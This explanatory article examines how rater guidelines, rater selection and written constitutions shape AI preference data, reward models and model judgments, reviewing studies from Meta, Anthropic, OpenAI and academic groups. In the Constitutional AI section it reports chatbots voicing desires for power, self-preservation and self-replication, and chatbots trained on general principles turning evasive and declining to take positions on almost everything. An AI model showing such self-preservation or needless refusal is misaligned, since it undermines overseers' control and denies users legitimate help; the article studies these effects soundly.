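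Meta's safety data give a rough idea of how much room for judgment a rule can leave. Raters chose the answer they preferred in each comparison and also marked each answer as safe or unsafe. The preferred answer was safe and the other unsafe in 18% of comparisons, both were safe in 47%, and both were unsafe in 35%. A rule to choose the safe answer would therefore have settled fewer than one in five comparisons. Meta's full guidelines may have helped with the rest, for example by ranking degrees of harm.

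Meta included no comparisons in which the rater had preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one, because it believed people would also prefer the safer answer. If raters did make such choices, Meta enforced its own rule by removing them after the raters had finished. A reward model trained on the remaining data would look as if every rater had put safety first. An outsider would need to know about both the filter and the guidelines to tell whose values the model reflects.

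### What a clean test would need

A clean test would randomly split raters into two groups and show both the same pairs of answers under different guidelines. Researchers would then train a preference model on each group's choices, starting from the same language model, and test both models on new choices from both groups. Kern and colleagues ran this kind of test with different screen layouts instead of different guidelines, and Meta's comparison of its two reward models has the same form. If the models were about 63% accurate and the choices were independent, about 4,000 new comparisons would give an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference in accuracy. More would be needed if each rater made several choices.

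Both groups would also need the same explanation of what their choices are for. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite research in which people sometimes overrode their own judgment when they believed they were teaching an AI system, because they wanted it to learn certain norms. If only one set of guidelines mentioned training, that difference alone could change the raters' choices.

One public dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, meets the first condition. It contains two rankings of the same pairs of answers, one for helpfulness and one for safety, so differences between the rankings can't come from differences in the conversations. But it could test the effect of guidelines only if the same raters had answered both questions or had been randomly split between them. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) uses these rankings together with Anthropic's harmlessness data, but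 doesn't report how the raters were divided between the questions.

### When principles leave the choice open

Buyl and colleagues wanted to measure how much room for judgment raters have. They call this discretion, a term from legal philosophy for the freedom a judge has to decide when the law doesn't settle a case.

They used 21 principles from *Collective Constitutional AI*, a project to develop a chatbot's principles with input from the public. The principles include being helpful, avoiding racism and sexism, and protecting free speech. For each pair of answers, the language model GPT-4o judged which answer each principle favored, if either. The researchers then sorted the comparisons into three kinds:

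- **Consensus:** at least one principle favors an answer, and none favors the other.
- **Conflict:** at least one principle favors each answer. "Take an aspirin" may be more helpful, for instance, while "See a doctor" does more to refer the user to an expert.
- **Indifference:** no principle favors either answer.

The principles conflicted in 15% to 20% of comparisons. Raters would have had to use their own judgment in those comparisons and in the ones where the principles were indifferent. Adding principles wouldn't necessarily reduce the number of comparisons that need judgment. As Buyl and colleagues point out, a new principle may settle some comparisons that the others left undecided, but it may also contradict them elsewhere. Under their own list, a chatbot should put the common good before individual preferences and also individual liberty before collective welfare.

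The most striking result concerns the comparisons that the principles did settle. The researchers call a choice arbitrary if it goes against a consensus:

| Labels | Choices against the consensus |
|---|---|
| Anthropic harmlessness data, raters | 28.9% |
| Anthropic harmlessness data, two newly trained reward models | 21.8% and 22.9% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, general preference | 14.4% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, helpfulness | 20.0% |
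| PKU-SafeRLHF, safety | 14.0% |

"Arbitrary" is too strong for these choices. The raters never saw the 21 principles, so they could not have disobeyed them. A consensus can also rest on a single principle that barely applies. The rater may then choose the other answer because it is clearer or better written, which none of the principles covers. And GPT-4o may have misjudged which answer a principle favored. Buyl and colleagues acknowledge that even deciding whether an answer rejects cruelty can take discretion.

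Random mistakes probably also account for some of the choices. The two reward models trained on Anthropic's data went against the consensus less often than the raters whose choices they learned from, which makes sense if some of the raters' departures followed no pattern a model could learn. The reward models still went against the consensus in more than a fifth of cases, which could reflect reasons that many raters shared, or the models' own errors.

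Of the comparisons in this study, the two PKU rankings come closest to changing only the question. Safety labels went against the consensus in 14.0% of cases and helpfulness labels in 20.0%. This is consistent with firmer rules leaving less to the rater, because the safety ranking had a fairly strict rule that an answer harmless in all 19 categories of harm always ranked above one that was not. But most of the 21 principles are about ethics and avoiding harm, so they would match safety labels better than helpfulness labels even if raters had equal freedom in both rankings.

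When principles conflicted, Buyl and colleagues recorded which one the rater's choice agreed with. They then calculated a priority for each principle, using the same kind of formula that turns raters' choices into scores for answers. In Anthropic's harmlessness data, rejecting conspiracy theories, racism, sexism and cruelty ranked near the top, and being helpful ranked near the bottom. This order reflects the instructions at least as much as the raters' values. The raters had been told to pick the more harmful answer, so they had little reason to reward helpfulness, however much they cared about it.

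For PKU-SafeRLHF, the question also affected the order of the principles. Compared with the general-preference labels, the helpfulness labels reversed 25.6% of the pairs of principles, and the safety labels reversed 32.1%. The researchers infer that people's general preferences gave more weight to helpfulness than to safety, but each figure has a standard error of about four percentage points, so the difference between them could easily be chance.

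The reward models' priorities were fairly close to the raters', but the chatbots trained with those reward models ordered the principles very differently. On Anthropic's data, a version of Llama 3 disagreed with the raters about the order of 69% of the pairs of principles before this training and 71% afterward. The researchers measured this by asking the chatbot to choose between two answers, and Llama 3 chose against the consensus about two-thirds of the time. It may have been bad at making such comparisons, which would be weak evidence about the answers it would write itself. Still, knowing where a reward model's values came from doesn't guarantee that the chatbot trained with it shares them.

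Asking raters about each rule separately leaves less to their discretion. Glaese and colleagues (2022) did this for DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow, asking raters both which answer they preferred and whether Sparrow had broken a specific rule. If a model is trained on labels for a rule against threats and learns to avoid making them, a developer can trace that behavior to the rule much more easily than if raters had only marked one answer as better. The raters still had to decide what counts as a threat. People may also be more lenient when they give a verdict than when they report features, as Balagopalan and colleagues found, so rule judgments and preferences could differ even if the same person gave both.

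### New raters and selected raters

A developer can also test the influence of raters by keeping the guidelines and changing the people. OpenAI did something close to this with InstructGPT, an early chatbot-like model that Ouyang and colleagues described in 2022. New raters, who had produced none of the training data, preferred its answers to those of the earlier GPT-3 about as often as the original raters did. The model had evidently learned more than the original raters' personal tastes. But both groups worked from OpenAI's instructions, so they could have agreed because of those instructions, shared tastes or an obvious difference in quality.

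OpenAI initially told raters to prioritize helpfulness to the user, but for the final evaluations it told them to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness. The raters who evaluated the model therefore applied different priorities from those behind much of its training data. OpenAI did not randomly assign raters to the two versions of the instructions, so this was not an experiment on guidelines.

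About 40 contractors worked on InstructGPT under explicit guidelines on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. Buyl and colleagues note that one of OpenAI's four criteria for selecting them was agreement with its own researchers. A company that hires raters who already share its judgments can pass its values to the preference model even on questions the guidelines don't cover. *Preference Annotation & RLHF* (2025), a set of university course slides, overlooks this selection when it argues that in such a small pool, the composition of the group "is the signal". Replacing those raters with a random sample might change the model a great deal, but the values lost would be the company's as much as the raters'.

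Outsiders could learn a fair amount about these early projects. Anthropic published its preference data and excerpts from its instructions, and Meta at least outlined how its guidelines for helpfulness and safety differed. Current practice is harder to examine. Lambert puts the cost of human data at hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars, and no open model has yet been released with all of its human preference data. Buyl and colleagues limited their study to two datasets because so little preference data was public.

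## Language models as raters that stay the same while instructions change

Human annotators get tired, remember earlier instructions and sometimes quit halfway through. A language model avoids these problems because its answer depends only on its weights (the numbers set during training) and the text it receives. If researchers send each combination of item and guideline as a separate query, nothing carries over from one guideline to the next. They can also set the temperature, which controls randomness in word choice, to zero, so that the same query produces almost the same answer each time.

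Researchers can have a language model label every item under both guidelines, observe both Y_ij(g) and Y_ij(h), and count the labels that changed. If they ask the same people to label the items twice, the first guideline may influence the second set of labels. Using separate groups avoids this carryover but can't show how many individual labels changed.

The drawback is that the model is also a rater, with leanings from its own training. Keeping the model constant keeps those leanings constant, but they still influence every label and can determine the effect a guideline appears to have. In the invented example of blunt and gentle replies, the rule made blunt choices more common in group A and less common in group B. A model that rated like group A would show only the increase, however many labels it produced.

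### Four models and 24 definitions

In *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection*, 354 people rated news articles for bias using different definitions. In the second part of the experiment, four language models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B) each rated all 300 articles under all 24 definitions, for 7,200 ratings per model. Each query contained one article and one definition, and the temperature was zero.

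For each kind of bias, this table gives the largest difference in average rating between the three concepts, in points on the six-point scale:

| Rater | Linguistic bias | Gender bias | Political bias | Context bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4o | 1.47 | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.13 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.25 | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
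| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.08 | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.71 |

In 15 of the 16 comparisons, changing the concept shifted the model's ratings about 1.3 to 4 times as much as people's. The exception was Llama on gender bias. It found almost no gender bias under any of the three concepts, with average ratings between 1.04 and 1.10. The researchers attribute the small difference between concepts to the ratings being near the bottom of the scale.

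The true ratios for political and context bias may be even higher. The human differences for these two concepts are only about 0.2 points, and with roughly 700 ratings per concept, the largest difference would typically be about 0.1 by chance alone.

The researchers suggest that people bring a general idea of bias to the task. Someone told to look for demeaning labels may still react to a loaded verb, while a model follows the definition more literally. They think the models' lead was smaller for linguistic bias because its three concepts share surface features, so a definition of one may also evoke the others.

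The models also received only one definition, repeated with every article, while participants had four to keep in mind. Participants could reopen the definitions, but did so only about 21% of the time for linguistic and context bias and 6.5% for gender and political bias. Some may have forgotten the definitions, but that can't fully explain the models' lead, which was much larger for context bias than for linguistic bias even though people reopened those two definitions equally often. Showing participants a single definition above every article, as Ross and colleagues did with Twitter's rule, would reveal how much of the gap remains.

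The choice of rater mattered about as much as the choice of definition. The models' overall averages were 0.7 to 1.0 points lower than people's (2.09 to 2.45, compared with 3.11). GPT-4o's and Claude's ratings correlated with each other at 0.73 to 0.82, but correlations between models and people were only 0.26 to 0.51. Human ratings of these articles were noisy, which limits how closely anything could match them. Still, a developer who compared the models only with each other would have seen them agree and missed how much they differed from people.

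Longer definitions of context bias lowered Llama's ratings and raised Qwen's. The two shifts were similar in size relative to the spread of each model's ratings. A researcher who had tested only one of the models could have drawn the wrong conclusion about the effect of longer definitions.

To check whether the results depended on setting the temperature to zero, the researchers reran GPT-4o at a temperature of 0.7 on 60 articles, with five ratings for each combination of article and definition. The concept still had a significant effect on all four kinds of bias.

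### Ten profiles for one model

A single model can't show whether a guideline makes different people agree more, so some researchers ask a model to answer as various people would. In *Trigger Warnings in Fanfiction*, a master's thesis at Leipzig University, Heineking (2024) used this method to test prescriptive labeling. The texts came from fan fiction posted online and tagged for abuse. Flan-T5 11B, an open model from Google, labeled 10,000 passages for each of three kinds of abuse. It answered under ten profiles, each specifying gender, race, age, education and political affiliation.

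The three prompts differed in how much they specified. The loose prompt told the model to imagine that the person had experienced abuse, directly or through a relative, and asked whether the passage needed a warning. The second prompt was the same but named the kind of abuse. The prescriptive prompt asked whether the passage contained acts or consequences of that kind of abuse, and listed examples.

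The table shows the average Cohen's kappa between pairs of profiles, followed by the share of "yes" labels, which can be calculated from Heineking's counts:

| Kind of abuse | Loose prompt | Kind of abuse named | Prescriptive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional | 0.55 (9%) | 0.67 (19%) | 0.86 (19%) |
| Physical | 0.56 (15%) | 0.77 (26%) | 0.94 (26%) |
| Sexual | 0.60 (19%) | 0.85 (43%) | 0.92 (20%) |

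Agreement was highest with the prescriptive prompt for all three kinds of abuse. Besides adding rules, that prompt replaced the question of whether a passage needed a warning with one about its content, and it dropped the instruction to imagine a history of abuse. Any of these changes could have brought the profiles closer together. Simply naming the kind of abuse also raised agreement considerably, whereas a one-sentence definition had not raised it among Röttger's human annotators.

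For sexual abuse, the list of examples made the labels more uniform partly by making the model miss cases. For one passage describing acts "without consent", five of the ten profiles answered yes to the loose prompt, two did when the prompt named sexual abuse, and none did with the prescriptive prompt, whose examples did not mention consent. Among 460 passages with words related to consent, all ten profiles said yes to 214 when the prompt named sexual abuse, but to only 102 with the prescriptive prompt. Heineking notes that this is a serious fault in a warning system, which should above all avoid missing cases. The kappa of 0.92 does not show this fault because it measures only agreement.

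These results are weak evidence about real annotators, as Heineking acknowledges. All ten profiles are the same model with a different sentence in the prompt. Their disagreements reflect what the model has learned to associate with, for example, a conservative woman with a college degree, which may be a stereotype. If a list of examples makes the profiles agree, the list may simply influence the model more than the sentence about the person does, which doesn't show that it would outweigh a real person's convictions.

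Heineking describes a 2024 study of simulated profiles led by Beck (not the Beck who studied screen layouts). In more than half of cases, models given a real annotator's profile failed to reproduce that person's label. Adding a profile changed over 40% of Flan-T5's answers. In the human ratings that Hu and Collier analyzed, demographics explain only a few percent of the variance. These figures measure different things, but they suggest that a profile can affect a model's answers far more than the same characteristics affect people's.

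The 2024 study did find that simulated profiles can help predict which texts people will disagree about, and Heineking chose Flan-T5 because it did this best. Flan-T5's predictions were much better for sentiment (an F1 score of 0.82) than for hate speech (0.41 and 0.44 on two datasets). Heineking's significance tests don't make up for this weakness, because they treat 45 pairs of profiles as independent when all 45 come from ten profiles and one model.

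### One rater, two sets of principles

Language models also act as raters when developers use their judgments to train other models. In Constitutional AI, a "feedback model" takes a question, two answers and a written principle, and outputs the probability that each answer is the better one. These probabilities serve as training targets for a preference model. The feedback model replaces the human raters, and the list of principles, or constitution, replaces their guidelines.

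In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) used this method at Anthropic to train two preference models with the same questions, pairs of answers and feedback model, but different principles. The questions were meant to draw out statements from a chatbot that showed one of five traits: a desire for power, self-preservation, self-replication or an identity of its own, or a taste for risk. The feedback model applied four principles written for each trait when training one preference model, and nine general principles, such as choosing the answer "less risky for humanity in the long run", when training the other. No one seems to have published a comparison this well controlled with human raters, although this one has only a single rater.

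Kundu and colleagues tested both preference models on nine sets of questions about these and related traits. The model trained on specific principles was somewhat better overall at preferring the harmless answer, but for some traits the difference was very small. The model trained on general principles did worst on statements about self-identity, which only the specific principles covered directly. It preferred the harmless answer only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Kundu and colleagues suggest that an AI's claim to an identity is less obviously connected to the good of humanity.

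Kundu and colleagues also compared the models on more conventional harms, using 500 comparisons where four crowdworkers had agreed which answer was less harmful. Here the order reversed, and the model trained on general principles picked that answer more often than the one trained on the more detailed list. So the principles changed what the preference model learned, and the more detailed list was better only for the subjects it covered.

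A third preference model, trained with the same general principles on a broader set of questions, was even better at recognizing harm. The general principles appeared to work for the nine sets of trait questions only with the largest preference model, which had 175 billion parameters, even though models of every size were trained on the same labels.

Kundu and colleagues then trained chatbots with some of these preference models. One was trained on the general principles plus human judgments of helpfulness. Crowdworkers found it nearly as helpful and harmless as a chatbot trained with an ordinary constitution, and it was much less likely to express a desire for power or survival. This comparison isolates the effect of the principles less well than the first, because the two chatbots' preference models differed in their training questions as well as their principles.

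Without the human judgments of helpfulness, the chatbot became evasive as training went on. Both chatbots trained on general principles also declined to take a position on almost everything, including whether a country should welcome immigrants. This would have been hard to predict from the nine principles, none of which calls for political neutrality. One principle favors answers implying that the AI "only has desires for the good of humanity", and the feedback model may have used it to reject answers that expressed any opinion.

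### A constitution from the public

The second experiment compared principles from different sources. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, asked 1,002 US adults to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals. Removing duplicates and unsuitable entries left 275 statements. The researchers used a statistical procedure to divide the voters into two opinion groups and kept the statements that both groups supported, with a cutoff equivalent to about 85% agreement in each group. They then reworded these statements as instructions, such as to choose the most respectful response.

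The researchers trained one model with this public constitution and another with Anthropic's own, which they call the standard constitution. They kept everything else identical, including the human feedback on helpfulness, the prompts and the random seeds. The two constitutions shared about half their ideas. The public one put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and more often described good behavior than bad.

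| | Public constitution | Standard constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge test (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics test (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness (Elo score) | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness (Elo score) | 0 | 22 |

Knowledge, mathematics and helpfulness hardly changed. The largest gap in the table is for harmlessness, but it is hard to interpret because a high score is good in the paper's text, while the paper's table labels the same numbers "harmfulness". The gap is also small, since a lead of 22 Elo points means winning about 53% of comparisons. Huang and colleagues call it barely significant, but with 500 comparisons for each pair of models, its standard error should be about 13 points, which would put it slightly short of the usual threshold.

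The clearest change was in social bias, which the researchers measured with a test of whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question doesn't contain enough information to answer it. The model trained on the public constitution was less biased on all nine dimensions. The improvement was comparatively large for disability, which fits the public constitution's emphasis on accessibility. But the researchers trained only one model on each constitution, so the nine results are not independent, and a second pair of models might have differed by more or less.

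When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained why the evidence shows it was real, while the standard model refused to answer. On political survey questions, however, the public model's answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of every political group, from very liberal to very conservative, apparently because it refused more often. Its position relative to those groups was not measurably different from the standard model's. This may be partly because a rule that appealed to only one side was unlikely to be selected for the constitution.

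Because the models differed only in their constitutions, Huang and colleagues can attribute differences in behavior to the constitutions with some confidence, but it is harder to tell which feature of a constitution was responsible. The standard constitution repeats some ideas and uses the word "harmless" six times, whereas the researchers merged repeated ideas in the public one. If training draws one principle at random for each comparison, as it did in Kundu and colleagues' work, an idea has more influence the more often it appears. Choosing a shorter list also changes how much influence each idea has. *C3AI* (2025) used statistical selection to reduce Anthropic's 58 principles to 15, four of which concern cultural sensitivity.

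Huang and colleagues did not directly measure whether the models followed their principles, and they left the model to resolve conflicts between principles. They also used the same harmful prompts for both models. If few of those prompts involved accessibility, for example, the feedback model had few chances to apply that principle.

### The same text read by different models

Neither training experiment changed the feedback model, so neither can show how much the result depended on it. Kundu and colleagues see this dependence as a potentially huge problem for general principles, because such principles leave the AI system to interpret what counts as good for humanity. Its interpretation will depend on its training data and is likely to vary by language and era. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), which compares alignment with legal interpretation, adds that the resulting bias toward well-represented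 perspectives may be hard to detect before anyone uses the system.

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares how five models judged whether chatbot responses complied with individual rules from a constitution. For two of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than 85% of scenarios. One called for recognizing a right to equality and fair treatment, and the other for indicating "a desire solely for humanity's benefit". The second rule resembles the general principles in the experiment by Kundu and colleagues, so a different feedback model might have produced quite different training labels from the same nine principles.

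The models may have disagreed less than the 85% figure suggests, because a single unusual model could cause all of these disagreements while the other four agreed every time. But the study also found that models differed in whether they read a rule narrowly or broadly when not told which to do. The same model could read one rule narrowly and another broadly, so no model was strict across all the rules.

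Models still disagree when the specification is longer. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), three models checked 5,000 responses against the Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% of the responses as problematic, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5% and OpenAI's o3 35.5%. Fleiss' kappa was 0.42, which implies that any two of the models agreed on about 72% of responses on average. That is about as low as the agreement among Röttger's annotators who gave personal opinions, and far below the agreement among those who followed detailed rules. A stress test favors difficult cases, so the models would probably agree more on everyday responses.

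The researchers traced most of the disagreements to different interpretations of the principles, not to oversights. In one case, the models disagreed about whether deliberately giving only part of the relevant information violates the principle of being factual. In another, o3 criticized a response about loan decisions for lacking a disclaimer about financial advice, even though the context was educational. The specification left both questions open, so each model's rating depended on its own interpretation. This also affects research on human raters. Buyl and colleagues relied on GPT-4o's reading of principles to measure how much discretion those principles leave to raters, and another model might have found conflicts in different places.

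More exact guidelines can bring models closer to an intended answer, at least where one exists. In *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation*, Kim, Kim and Aizawa (2026) gave GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek models guidelines that experts had written for human annotators marking the names of diseases, chemicals and other entities in medical abstracts. The models' labels matched the experts' more closely with the guidelines than without them. The models could presumably recognize a disease without guidelines, but they had no way to tell, for instance, whether a project required marking each symptom in a list. Smaller models did not follow the guidelines reliably in pilot tests, so the researchers left them out.

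Kim and colleagues also had models improve the guidelines. A model labeled ten abstracts, and the researchers' program identified its most common type of error. The model then explained the error and added a general rule to the guidelines to prevent it. The revisions helped on a separate set of 100 abstracts, though the researchers see much room for improvement. Expert labels served as a check on each revision. A chatbot's constitution has no such labels, so a model that revised it to remove ambiguity could write its own interpretation into the rules. In later comparisons, that interpretation would appear to come from the guidelines.

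A developer could separate the influence of the written principles from that of the rater's training by having several feedback models compare the same pairs of answers under each of several constitutions, then training a preference model on the labels from each combination. If preference models that shared a constitution resembled each other more than those that shared a feedback model, the written principles would be the stronger influence. The opposite result would mean that the rater's training mattered more. Four constitutions and four feedback models would require 16 preference models, but no new human labels.
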